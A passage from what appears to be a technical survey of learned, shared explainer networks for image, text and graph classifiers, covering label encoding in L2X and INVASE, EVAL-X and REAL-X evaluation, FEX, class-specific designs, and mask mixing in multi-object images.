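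Each masking network was trained on 250,000 images and tested on localisation. A mask succeeds if the tightest box around its high values has an intersection over union above 0.5 with an annotator's box. For GoogLeNet, the masking network failed on 36.9% of images, compared with 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's per-image masks and 46.3% for a fixed box in the centre. A VGG network trained on annotators' boxes failed on 34.3%.

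Dabkowski and Gal argue that per-image masks do worse because they overfit. In their account, a mask fitted to one image needs a heavy smoothness penalty to suppress adversarial patterns, and this blurs the mask, while a network shared across all images cannot produce such patterns as easily. Their explanation is plausible, but the 6.2-point difference does not isolate the effect of sharing one network, because Fong and Vedaldi's masks are also optimized only for the deletion game and use no pretrained encoder. The encoder is not essential for sensible masks, since a masking network trained from random weights also outlined objects clearly in the small CIFAR-10 photographs.

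A conference reviewer of Dabkowski and Gal's paper objected that it measures saliency only indirectly, through localisation and a metric of its own. The metric is log(area) − log(p), where area is the area of the box around the mask and p is the classifier's probability for the class when it sees only the contents of that box, enlarged. Lower scores are better. The masking network scored 0.318, and the annotators' boxes scored 0.284, better than any method in the comparison. Annotators drew those boxes without reference to any classifier, so a network that had only learned to outline objects would do well on both tests.

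### Selecting a subset of features

A mask over an image can take intermediate values. For text and tables, a list of the few features that matter is often more useful, and Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, trained a shared network, L2X, to produce one. The user sets the number of features k. A selector network reads the input X and chooses a subset S of that size, with the aim of maximising the mutual information between the selected features X_S and the explained model's output Y. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Here it equals, up to a constant, the expected log-probability of Y given the selected features:

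$$I(X_S;Y)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log P_m(Y\mid X_S)\bigr]+\text{const}\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log g_\alpha(Y\mid X_S)\bigr]+\text{const}$$

Computing P_m(Y | X_S) exactly requires averaging the model's output over every way of filling in the missing features. Chen and colleagues instead use a second network, the predictor g_α, which receives the input with all unselected features set to zero. No predictor can have a higher expected log-probability than the true distribution, so the expected log-probability under g_α is a lower bound, and they train the selector and predictor together to raise it.

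Choosing a feature is a discrete step with no gradient, so L2X uses a smooth approximation called the Gumbel-softmax trick. Suppose the selector gives three words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their logarithms are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30. L2X adds random noise to each, say 0.2, 0.9 and −0.3, which gives −0.16, −0.71 and −2.60. It then divides these values by a temperature τ and applies the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. At τ = 1 the weights are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. At τ = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, they are 0.996, 0.004 and 0.000, so the first word gets nearly all the weight but the function still has a gradient. L2X repeats the draw k times and keeps each word's largest weight. To explain a new input, it skips the noise and returns the k top-scoring features.

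Chen and colleagues kept ten words from each film review and passed only those to the model being explained. Its prediction stayed the same for 90.8% of reviews. People who saw only the ten words agreed with the model 84.4% of the time, slightly more often than people who read the whole review (83.3%). On images of the handwritten digits 3 and 8, keeping four of the 49 patches preserved 95.8% of predictions.

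A fixed k is a poor fit when one input needs two features and another needs twenty, so *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) lets the number vary. Its selector assigns each feature a probability of being kept, and the loss adds a penalty λ for each feature kept. Training uses a method from reinforcement learning. The selector draws a subset, the predictor computes the log-probability of the correct output from that subset, and a baseline network computes the same quantity from the complete input. The selector's weights are then adjusted so that it more often draws subsets that score well relative to the baseline. As in L2X, the predictor learns alongside the selector.

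### Label encoding

Because L2X and INVASE train the selector and predictor jointly, their selections can encode the label, as in the counting task. For example, given pictures of dogs and cats, the selector can identify the class from the whole picture and keep a single pixel, the top-left corner for a dog and the top-right corner for a cat. The predictor then learns to infer the class from the pixel's position and is correct every time. Keeping the dog's face would require hundreds of pixels and predict no better, so training leads the selector to keep the corner pixels, although they have nothing to do with dogs or cats.

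Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that this is the general outcome of the joint objective. If the input determines the label and there are no more classes than features, the best solution under a penalty on the number of selected features keeps at most one. When labels are noisy, different subsets of features can encode different label probabilities. They also observed this failure in an experiment where L2X, limited to one pixel per image, classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy, even though no single pixel can distinguish ten digits.

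The mutual-information bound does not prevent this, because the predictor trains only on subsets that the selector chose. It therefore learns the probability of the label given both the kept values and the selector's choice, which itself carries information. Covert and colleagues point out that L2X can be interpreted in information-theoretic terms only if the predictor's output equals the probability of the label given the kept values alone.

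In a less obvious form of the failure, the selector omits features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues use the example of predicting deaths among patients with chest pain. An abnormal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, means that cardiac imaging is informative, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector trained jointly with the predictor can use the troponin level to choose the right image and then leave troponin out, because the choice of image already gives the predictor that information. In three synthetic datasets with one such switching feature, L2X selected the feature in only 24 to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38 to 47%, although it matters in every case. *Hide&Seek* (2026) shows that L2X and INVASE can leak information through switching features in a broader setting, with no limit on the number of classes.

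### The EVAL-X test and the REAL-X remedy

To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues evaluate selections with a predictor that has never trained on them. Their test, EVAL-X, fits the predictor q on randomly masked inputs:

$$\max_{\eta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\mathcal{B}(0.5)}\bigl[\log q(y\mid m(x,r);\eta)\bigr]$$

The random mask r keeps each feature with probability one half, regardless of the input, and m(x, r) is the masked input. A corner pixel is therefore as likely to be kept in a picture of a dog as in one of a cat, so the predictor can't learn to infer the class from which pixels are kept. The predictor is also trained on incomplete inputs, unlike a classifier trained only on whole pictures.

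REAL-X builds the same idea into training. At each step, the predictor updates on random masks only, while the selector updates to raise that predictor's score on its own selections, minus a price per feature. To check that any gain comes from this separation and not from a better optimiser, Jethani and colleagues also built BASE-X, which uses the same optimisation but trains the two networks jointly. On handwritten digits, where a network with all the pixels is 97.8% accurate, they found:

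| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor (%) | Accuracy under EVAL-X (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

L2X's accuracy falls to roughly that of guessing among ten digits. However, the set-up disadvantaged the joint methods. For each method, the researchers chose the setting with the fewest features whose accuracy stayed within 5% of the full network's. This rule favours settings where the method has learned a code, because a code stays accurate with almost no features. The table also does not undermine the 90.8% that Chen and colleagues reported on film reviews, because they used the frozen explained model for that check. A frozen model cannot learn a code, though it does receive unfamiliar inputs.

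REAL-X also has an advantage in the table because its training closely imitates the test. In the chest X-ray experiment, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X, which is close to chance because about half the X-rays showed an enlarged heart. As a more independent check, two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were sufficient for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, against 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. This is evidence that REAL-X's selections are medically plausible, but not that they are faithful.

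Because REAL-X's predictor has to handle random subsets of features, more of the features REAL-X selected on the synthetic data were irrelevant, up to 10.7% compared with at most 3.1% for INVASE.

### An exact definition of encoding

The corner pixels are an obvious case, but it is harder to say in general when a selection encodes. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, reduce it to one question. Someone already knows the values of the kept features. Does learning that the explainer chose those features say anything more about the label? Formally, let e(x) be the selected subset and let E_v equal 1 when e(x) = v and 0 otherwise. An explanation encodes if, for some set of explanations that occurs with positive probability,

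$$y\not\perp E_v\mid x_v=a$$

which means that the label y still depends on E_v once the values a of the features in v are known.

One of their examples has three coin flips, a, b and c. If c is 1, the label copies a with probability 0.9, and if c is 0, it copies b with probability 0.9. An explainer could show a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, and never show c. Given only that a = 1, the probability that the label is 1 is 0.7, the average of 0.9 (when c is 1) and 0.5 (when c is 0). The explainer encodes because its choice to show a also implies that c = 1, which raises the probability to 0.9.

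EVAL-X scores an explanation by the average log-probability of the label given the shown values alone. For this example the scores work out as follows, with higher values better:

| Features shown | Encodes? | EVAL-X score |
|---|---|---|
| c, with a or b as c dictates | No | −0.33 |
| a or b as c dictates, without c | Yes | −0.44 |
| Always a | No | −0.61 |
| Always c | No | −0.69 |

Puli and colleagues prove that the best possible score always goes to an explanation that does not encode. But if the user allows only one feature, an encoding explanation scores best among those allowed. This affects REAL-X, which optimises the same kind of score. Puli and colleagues tested it on images made of four patches, in which a coloured patch determines whether the upper or the lower animal photograph sets the label. Limited to one patch, REAL-X showed the relevant animal and hid the colour on every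 image in the dataset. Random masks during training remove codes based on position, but a tight limit on the number of features can bring back the switching-feature problem.

In text, selections that encode the predicted label can also pass the test, because words that signal a class are easy to find. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a method that does this deliberately. It takes the model's predicted label for a film review and picks words that are statistically typical of that label, without querying the model further. Ten such words per review scored 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X, high enough to pass as a legitimate explanation.

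Puli and colleagues propose a stricter score, STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty for the extra information in E_v. With a large enough penalty, every encoding explanation scores below every non-encoding one. In their experiments, a penalty weight of 20 was enough to separate the known cases. However, estimating the penalty requires training more models, and poor estimates can lead to wrong rankings.

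### Which training designs are exposed

How vulnerable a method is to label encoding depends mainly on which network evaluates the masks during training. L2X and INVASE are fully vulnerable because their predictor learns from the selector's output. L2X takes its labels from the explained model instead of the dataset, which *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) makes explicit by rewriting L2X's objective with the fixed classifier as the target. This does not protect L2X, because the predictor can decode those labels just as well.

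Dabkowski and Gal's masking network avoids this problem. Its masks go to the frozen classifier, which cannot learn a code, so a single corner pixel would not make it output "dog". The masking network could still exploit the classifier's existing odd responses to incomplete pictures. Dabkowski and Gal consider adversarial masks possible in theory but hard for a shared network to learn.

Phang and colleagues tried to reduce such adversarial effects by continuing to train the classifier on masked images. They kept a pool of 30 earlier versions of the classifier and drew from it when training the masker. In principle this reopens the loophole, since the classifier can now learn from the shapes of the masks, though a code would have to work for many versions at once. Their masks passed checks including ROAR, which removes the most important pixels from all images and trains a new classifier on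 the rest. However, Puli and colleagues prove that an encoding explanation can get the best possible ROAR score, so passing ROAR does not rule out encoding.

### Learning from rewards instead of reference explanations

Some shared explainers, including networks that predict Shapley values, learn from quantities defined by an existing explanation method. Pan, Moniz and Chawla (2024), in *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer*, presented at the IJCAI conference in 2025, avoid such references and need no gradients from the explained model either. Their explainer, FEX, learns from a reward:

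$$c(m,x)=\frac{f(m\odot x)}{K_m}$$

where f is the frozen model's probability for the class and K_m is the number of features that the mask m keeps. The explainer network g(x) outputs a probability of keeping each feature. During training, FEX draws several masks from these probabilities, queries the model on each masked input and compares the rewards with a second network's estimate of the average reward. Masks that beat the estimate become more likely. A standard safeguard from reinforcement learning limits how far the probabilities can move in one update.

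Pan and colleagues intend the output to approximate an average over all masks, weighted by reward. In the earlier two-patch image, where the classifier scored 0.5 for patch A alone, 0.3 for B alone and 0.9 for both, the rewards are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.45. The weighted average keeps A with probability 0.76 and B with probability 0.60. Maximising the expected reward instead gives 1 for A and 0 for B, because A alone is the single best mask. FEX has a term that encourages varied masks, but its weight is only 0.00001. If the trained explainer gives graded scores, the likely reasons are its other regularisation and the short training. The reward itself favours a small sufficient selection, which carries a risk of hindsight bias.

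In the image experiments, Pan and colleagues explained a vision transformer. They removed patches starting with the most important and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. FEX scored 0.322, against 0.459 for FastSHAP, a Shapley-value network, and 0.504 for RISE with 100 queries per image. But this version of FEX was trained on 1.3 million images and FastSHAP on 50,000, because training FastSHAP on all of them was too slow. When both were trained on 50,000 images, FEX still did better on this test (0.357 against 0.459), but FastSHAP did slightly better when the least important patches were removed first (0.708 against 0.689, where higher is better) and on overlap with object outlines (a mean IoU of 0.481 against 0.469).

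Training FEX on the full set took about five hours on one A100 GPU. Explaining 1,000 images then took 7 seconds, compared with 260 seconds for RISE.

### How much data a shared masker needs

A researcher may not have 250,000 images, let alone 1.3 million. Phang and colleagues tested how few images a masker needs, using ImageNet, which has up to 1,250 training images per class. Their masker is a small convolutional network that takes the outputs of the classifier's last layers as input, but not the class. Trained on ten images per class, or 10,000 in total, it had a localisation error of 38.5%. The error was 37.8% when they used all the images for the same number of training steps, and 35.8% when they trained the masker fully. Most of the 2.7-point gap therefore came from shorter training.

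The variety of classes in the training set mattered more than the number of images. Training on 10 images from each of 1,000 classes gave a lower error than training on 125 images from each of 100 classes, although the second set is larger. The masker probably needs few training images because its inputs include the classifier's last layers, which already represent which objects are where. When Phang and colleagues gave it only the first layer, localisation became much worse.

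These figures come from the masker trained against the pool of changing classifiers. Phang and colleagues warn that such a masker searches for anything a classifier of this kind could use, and may be inadequate for interpreting a specific classifier. They also measured localisation, and learning to outline objects may take fewer examples than learning one classifier's peculiarities.

FEX, which does explain one frozen model, gained much more from additional data. Going from 50,000 to 1.3 million images improved its mean IoU from 0.469 to 0.659 and its score for removing the top patches from 0.357 to 0.322 (lower is better). Phang and colleagues held the number of training steps fixed, but Pan and colleagues made one pass through each set, so FEX processed about 26 times as many images when trained on the larger set. Some of its improvement may therefore come from longer training.

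## Ways to make a shared explainer class-specific

A masking network trained on images of every class may still be unable to explain a particular class. The first network that Dabkowski and Gal trained received a class as input but learned to ignore it. An explainer can be made class-specific through the choice of network, the network's input or its output, and these three options require different amounts of resources.

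### What each design costs

If each class has its own explainer, the user runs the one for the class of interest. A single explainer can instead take a vector specifying the class along with the input, as Dabkowski and Gal's does. An explainer with an output map for each class returns all the maps together. The table assumes C classes, N training inputs spread evenly over them, and a main network body with P parameters.

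| Design | Parameters | Training inputs per class | Forward passes to explain C classes | Adding a class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate explainers | C × P | N/C, or all N if other classes serve as counterexamples | C, each through a different network | Train one new network |
| One explainer told the class | P plus one vector per class | All N for the body, N/C plus wrong-class requests for each vector | C, though layers before the class input run only once | Fit one new vector |
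| One output map per class | P plus one set of output weights per class | All N for the body, N/C as positive examples for each map | 1 | Fit one new set of output weights |

*T-TAME* (Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris, 2024) uses the output-map design to explain a vision transformer with 1,000 ImageNet classes. All classes share about 1.8 million of the explainer's weights, which process features from three of the transformer's layers, each 768 channels wide. A last layer adds 2,305 weights per class, for a total of about 4.1 million. A thousand separate explainers with one map each would need about 1.8 billion weights, and each would have only about 1,300 images of its own class to learn from.

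An explainer that outputs a separate map for each class needs enough memory to hold them all. With 1,000 classes, full-resolution masks for one 224-by-224-pixel image contain about 50 million values. T-TAME's maps for the transformer are only 14 by 14, so all 1,000 contain 196,000 values.

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang et al., 2019) trains one word selector for positive reviews and another for negative reviews, each on reviews of both classes. The positive selector picks words from positive reviews in one mode and from negative reviews in another, and a discriminator is trained to tell the two selections apart. The second mode is trained to imitate the first, so the first gains only from words that negative reviews rarely contain. Suppose "superb" occurs in 20% of positive reviews and 2% of negative ones, while almost every review contains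 a comma. The second mode can match a comma but cannot match "superb" often enough. This rules out simple label codes, such as a comma for positive and a full stop for negative. The selectors learn from true labels rather than from a frozen model, so they show what separates the classes in the data, which an existing classifier may or may not use.

The designs can also overlap. Gkartzonika, Gkalelis and Mezaris (2022), in *Learning visual explanations for DCNN-based image classifiers using an attention mechanism*, present L-CAM, which computes the map for class c as a weighted sum of the K feature maps in the frozen classifier's last convolutional layer:

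$$L^{(c)}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k^{(c)}A_k+b^{(c)}$$

For VGG-16, K is 512, so each class has 513 parameters. L-CAM can return all 1,000 maps in one pass, like an output-map explainer, but each training image updates only the weights of the class that the classifier predicted, and the classes share no trained parameters. L-CAM is therefore a set of 1,000 very small per-class explainers on one frozen base. Adding a class requires fitting 513 more parameters and leaves the other maps unchanged.

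The last column of the table does not account for the fact that a classifier usually needs retraining when it gains a class, after which every existing explainer describes the old model. The old explainers remain valid only if the existing weights stay frozen and the new class gets its own output layer. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Graph Explanations*, cover this case with an explainer called TAGE. They explain a frozen graph network that turns each graph or node into an embedding, a vector of numbers, followed by a small predictor for each task. To specify which task TAGE should explain, they compute the gradient of that task's predictor output with respect to the embedding, keep the positive entries, and pass the result to TAGE as a condition vector. During training they use random condition vectors instead, so TAGE is not tied to a fixed list of tasks and does not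 need retraining when a new predictor is added.

### One sigmoid mask per class

Stalder and colleagues chose the output-map design for photographs that can have several labels. Their explainer is DeepLabV3, an architecture for outlining objects, with a ResNet-50 base. They train it from scratch because pretrained segmentation weights could add knowledge of object outlines that did not come from the classifier. For each class c, the explainer outputs a full-resolution mask s_c. A sigmoid keeps each value between 0 and 1 independently of the other classes, so a pixel can belong to several masks or to none.

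During training, Stalder and colleagues merge these masks into two. The target mask m takes, at each pixel, the highest value among the masks of the classes present in the picture. The non-target mask n does the same for all other classes. Suppose a four-pixel picture shows a dog and a sofa, with a dog mask of (0.9, 0.7, 0.1, 0.0) and a sofa mask of (0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.1). The target mask is then (0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.1). The frozen classifier F sees the picture x twice, once multiplied by m and once multiplied by 1 − m, and the loss has four terms:

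$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_c+\lambda_e\mathcal{L}_e+\lambda_a\mathcal{L}_a+\lambda_{tv}\mathcal{L}_{tv}$$

The classification term applies to the kept part. With p = F(x ⊙ m) and Y the set of classes present, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_c=-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\Bigl([c\in Y]\log p_c+[c\notin Y]\log(1-p_c)\Bigr)$$

where a square bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The term is low when the classifier still recognises every present class in the kept part and reports no others.

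The entropy term applies to the removed part, with p̃ = F(x ⊙ (1 − m)):

$$\mathcal{L}_e=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\tilde p_c\log\tilde p_c$$

If the probabilities sum to one, the entropy term is lowest when all classes are equally likely, at 5% each for the twenty VOC classes. It therefore penalises a confident prediction of any class, whereas Dabkowski and Gal's deletion term lowers only the score of the chosen class, so the classifier can still confidently assign the removed part to another class.

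The area term is

$$\mathcal{L}_a=\mathcal{A}(m)+\mathcal{A}(n)+\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{c\in Y}\mathcal{B}(s_c)$$

where 𝒜 is the average mask value. The bounding measure ℬ keeps each present class's mask between a minimum share a and a maximum share b of the picture. It adapts the sorting penalty with which Fong and colleagues fixed a mask's area. After sorting the values from high to low, ℬ penalises any shortfall from 1 within the first share a and any value above 0 after the first share b. Take five pixels with sorted values 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, a minimum of 20% and a maximum of 60%. The highest value is 0.1 too low, and the last two are 0.3 and 0.1 too high, so ℬ is 0.5 / 5 = 0.10. The second and third pixels incur no penalty from ℬ, although 𝒜(m) still pushes them down.

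The smoothness term adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels in m and in n and divides by the number of pixels.

In a single picture of a dog and a sofa, the explainer could swap the "dog" and "sofa" masks without changing m or n, so all four terms of this loss would stay the same. It learns which mask belongs to which class from other pictures. When a dog appears on grass, marking the dog in the sofa mask enlarges n and leaves the dog mask empty, and both raise the loss. If two classes always occurred together in the training data, swapping their masks would never change the loss.

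### True labels or the model's predictions

The labels in Y determine which masks go into m. Stalder and colleagues use the true labels from the classifier's training data, partly because using a multi-label classifier's predictions would require a cut-off to decide, for example, whether a score of 0.4 for "bottle" counts as a prediction. They also use true labels so that the explainer can learn about objects the classifier misses. They acknowledge that predicted labels may suit a classifier with many false positives on its training set, but say theirs did not have many.

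The risk is clearest when the classifier makes a mistake on a training picture. Suppose it reports a bottle where the labels list none. The bottle mask then belongs to n, where any area raises the loss, and the classification term favors an m that hides whatever triggered "bottle". The explainer therefore learns to return nothing for a score the classifier gave. Now suppose the labels list a bottle that the classifier cannot detect. The area bound still requires a mask of at least the minimum size, and the explainer can satisfy it by outlining the bottle, since it has learned from other pictures what bottles look like. That mask would show where the bottle is, not what the classifier used. The explainer would then mark what some classifier could use, like the masker that Phang and colleagues trained against a pool of classifiers.

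Stalder and colleagues therefore assume that the classifier performs very well on the training set. On test photographs, however, VGG-16 found 63.9% of the labelled classes in VOC and 45.4% in COCO, a larger collection of everyday scenes. These figures do not measure its errors on the training set, but they show that it often misses objects in new pictures, the kind users would want explained.

The examples in the paper's supplement are mixed. In one test picture without a bottle, VGG-16 gave "bottle" a probability above 60%, and the explainer also produced a substantial bottle mask, reproducing the classifier's mistake despite being trained on true labels. In rare other cases, the strongest mask belonged to a class that was not the classifier's top choice, which is a fault in an explanation. Stalder and colleagues suggest that the explainer may have learned to detect those objects better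 than the classifier.

L-CAM and T-TAME train on the classifier's top prediction instead. Both explain ImageNet classifiers, which choose one class per picture, so they need no cut-off. For each image, T-TAME applies the classification loss to the predicted class's map and only the size and roughness penalties to the maps of randomly chosen other classes. This resembles Dabkowski and Gal's use of wrong classes. When a randomly chosen class happens to be in the picture, training shrinks its map even though that map should not be empty.

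Maps trained on a classifier's predictions can show where it relies on context. Using L-CAM, Gkartzonika and colleagues found that VGG-16 recognised "rugby ball" mostly by the players and the field, and misclassified pictures of the ball that lacked them.

### A linear surrogate for every class at once

*An Additive Instance-wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) builds on LIME's linear surrogates instead of masks. Its method, AIM, trains one network to output the surrogate's coefficients for all classes at once, directly from an input x. With d features and C classes, the coefficients form a d-by-C matrix W_x, which has 1,600 entries for a 400-word news article and four topics. To explain one topic, the user takes the words with the highest weights in its column.

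A second network, the selector, gives each word a probability of being kept. AIM draws a random selection z from these probabilities, hides the other words, and asks the explained model for its predicted class ỹ on the partial text. The matrix has to reproduce that answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_1=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Bigl[\mathrm{CE}\bigl(\tilde y,\ \mathrm{softmax}(W_x^{T}z)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when the surrogate gives ỹ a high probability. Suppose a review contains the words "great" and "awful". "Great" has a weight of 2 for positive and 0 for negative, and "awful" has a weight of 0 for positive and 3 for negative. With both words visible, the surrogate gives "negative" a probability of 0.73. With "awful" hidden, it gives "positive" a probability of 0.88. If the explained model's prediction also changes when "awful" is hidden, these weights fit well.

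AIM adds two more terms. The first trains a third network to predict the explained model's answer on the full text from the selected words alone, as in L2X. This steers the selector towards informative words. The second is a penalty that keeps W_x sparse. Vo and colleagues train all three networks together.

Besides handling a different type of data, AIM differs from Stalder and colleagues' explainer in how it is trained. Hiding a word can change the predicted class, so a single review can provide training examples for several columns. Swapping two columns would change the surrogate's output, so the loss ties each column to its class even within one text. AIM also needs only the explained model's predicted classes, whereas Stalder and colleagues have to pass gradients through the classifier. The disadvantage is that predicted classes don't include confidence, so if hiding a word lowers the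 score from 0.99 to 0.60, the training target stays the same.

Joint training carries some risk of label encoding, because the third network learns from the selector's choices. The explanation does not depend directly on such a code, because it comes from W_x, which is trained on the frozen model's outputs. But the network that produces W_x takes the whole text as input, so it could infer the original prediction and give weight for that class to almost any word. This would fit well as long as most partial texts kept the same prediction. The sparsity penalty and a varied set of partial texts make this harder.

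Vo and colleagues tested whether the columns are class-specific by giving the explained model only the top ten words for a chosen class and checking whether it predicted that class. The ranges below cover the classes in each dataset.

| Dataset | Classes | AIM (%) | LIME (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 2 | 98.1–99.0 | 50.0–50.5 |
| HateXplain social media posts | 2 | 87.8–88.6 | 24.3–74.2 |
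| AG News articles | 4 | 54.6–84.7 | 22.9–26.7 |

AIM's word lists for different classes hardly overlap, with an average intersection over union of 0.4% on IMDB and 9.2% on AG News. In an article about a scientist's data on heart attacks linked to the drug Vioxx, AIM picked "attacks", "people" and "lawyer" for the topic "World", and "scientist" and "data" for "Sci/Tech".

AIM finds different words for different classes, but the test is weak evidence that the explained model relied on them. Ten isolated words are an unfamiliar input, and words that are merely typical of a class can produce the desired prediction, as *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* showed for the EVAL-X test. An IMDB score near 98% for "negative" also means that ten words from an enthusiastic review are usually enough for the model to classify it as negative. The model did not classify the full review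 as negative, so those words did not decide its prediction.

### Separate explainers against a shared one

Two direct comparisons exist for graphs, and both include PGExplainer (*Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, 2020). PGExplainer is a network that scores every edge, using the same parameters for all the graphs it explains. *Towards Multi-Grained Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu et al., 2021) compares a single PGExplainer, as the shared explainer, with its own method, ReFine, which trains one such scorer per class. It also tests a version without ReFine's other additions, which differs from PGExplainer mainly in having a separate scorer for each class. The main measure is whether the explained model makes the same prediction when given only the top-ranked edges, averaged over shares from 10% to 100% of the edges.

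| Dataset | Classes | One shared explainer | Separate explainers | Separate, with contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 2 | 0.631 | 0.888 | 0.945 |
| VG-5 (scenes) | 5 | 0.790 | 0.891 | 0.906 |
| MNIST (digits as graphs) | 10 | 0.504 | 0.526 | 0.587 |
| BA-3motif (synthetic) | 3 | 0.586 | 0.610 | 0.616 |
| BA-3motif, recall of true edges | 3 | 0.293 | 0.248 | 0.299 |

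The contrastive loss in the last column makes explanations more alike within a class and less alike between classes. Even without this loss, separate explainers preserved the prediction better on all four datasets. The size of the gain is hard to interpret because it is largest on Mutagenicity, where PGExplainer did worse than a plain gradient method (0.769), so the shared baseline may have trained badly. Separate scorers also multiply the number of parameters by the number of classes.

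The last row is the only one with a known correct answer, because a small attached shape determines the class in the synthetic graphs. It gives recall, which counts how many of the shape's edges are among the top five. Separate explainers without the contrastive loss had lower recall than the shared one, although they were better at restoring the prediction. A scorer that serves only one class can favour edges typical of that class, which helps restore the prediction but doesn't necessarily help find the shape. With the contrastive loss, separate explainers had recall only 0.006 higher than the shared one.

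Xie and colleagues obtained the opposite result when they compared TAGE with a separate PGExplainer for each task. Their tasks are yes-or-no predictions that share one graph network, much like the classes of a multi-label classifier. They measured fidelity, the fall in the predicted class's probability after removing the top-ranked edges. The averages over tasks are:

| Dataset | Separate explainer, own task | Separate explainer, another task | One explainer told the task |
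|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules (4 tasks) | 0.34 | −0.04 | 0.42 |
| Proteins (5 tasks) | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Online shop (3 tasks) | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

TAGE scored higher on all twelve tasks. It also trained only once, in 1,405 seconds on the protein data, while PGExplainer took 7,117 seconds per task. For all 121 protein tasks, Xie and colleagues estimate a total of 0.83 days for TAGE and 10.7 days for PGExplainer.

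Xie and colleagues had expected the specialised explainers to do better, and they attribute the result to TAGE's training objective. PGExplainer is trained to preserve a task's prediction, which very different embeddings can produce. TAGE is trained to preserve the relevant parts of the embedding itself, which gives it a stronger training signal. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of sharing. It is also doubtful because the specialised explainers were evidently poor on the online-shop dataset, where those trained for the wrong task did as well as those trained for the right one. For sellers, the explainer trained on buyers scored 0.55, while the sellers' own explainer scored only 0.32.

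The two studies are compatible if the benefit comes from knowing the class and not from having separate parameters. Wang and colleagues compared separate explainers with a shared PGExplainer, which is not given the class. TAGE takes the class as input and shares its parameters across classes. Testing this directly would require comparing separate and class-conditioned explainers with the same loss and the same total number of parameters, which neither study did. Dividing the data by class leaves each separate explainer with fewer examples, but this may matter less than it seems, because PGExplainer already performed relatively well with few training graphs.

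For images, there appears to be no direct comparison. The closest substitute is a comparison of L-CAM, which trains separate parameters for each class, with T-TAME, which shares some across classes. Ntrougkas and colleagues tested both on the same 2,000 ImageNet pictures with VGG-16. After masking, the predicted class's score fell by an average of 12.15% with L-CAM and 9.33% with T-TAME, and it rose for 40.75% of pictures with L-CAM and 50.00% with T-TAME. T-TAME did better on both measures, but it uses features from three layers of the classifier and L-CAM from only one, so the improvement may come from the additional features.

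## Images with several objects

In a photograph of a dog on a sofa, the evidence for "dog" and for "sofa" is in different places. An explainer that covers every class has to distinguish the two. Training helps little with this, because the labels identify the objects present but not their locations.

### How the objects get mixed

The simplest failure is a mask that ignores class. *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* (2018) trains one masking network to find all the regions that any plausible classifier might use. In the dog-and-sofa picture, those regions include both objects. The mask separates them from the background, but a user who asks why the classifier reported a dog gets the sofa as well.

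Giving every class its own mask does not fully solve the problem. Stalder and colleagues merge the masks of all the classes present before computing their loss, so swapping the dog and sofa masks in a single picture does not change the loss. Overlap between masks can also go unpenalized. In the four-pixel picture, the dog mask is (0.9, 0.7, 0.1, 0.0) and the sofa mask is (0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.1). If the dog mask spreads onto the sofa and becomes (0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.0), the merged mask is still (0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.1), so the loss stays the same as long as the dog mask remains within its maximum area.

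Other training pictures correct a swap, but they do not strictly rule out this kind of spreading. A picture with only one of the two objects does not penalise the rule "if there is a dog, mark the sofa as well". An explainer would have to learn that rule on top of the simpler one of marking the dog, so it is not the most likely outcome.

Classes that often occur together add to the difficulty. Because the masks may overlap, the explainer can learn which classes accompany each other. This is useful if the classifier relies on the same association but misleading otherwise. When Stalder and colleagues explained a ResNet-50 on VOC, the masks of several classes occasionally overlapped, which they attribute to regions relevant to more than one class. On COCO, the explainer for ResNet-50 sometimes marked an area along the top of the image, but only in images with people. They think better tuning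 would probably help. A patch that appears in the same place whenever a class is present is hard to interpret as evidence from the individual image.

### Masking a cat picture with the dog mask

Stalder and colleagues measured the mixing directly on VOC-2007, with VGG-16 as the explained model. They chose five classes: cats and dogs, which appear in similar settings; people, who appear with almost everything; cars, which often have people inside; and bottles, which VGG-16 has trouble recognising. They applied each of the five class masks in turn to every test picture containing a cat and recorded the cat score, then did the same for the other four classes. With a good explainer, the cat score stays high under the cat mask and low under the others.

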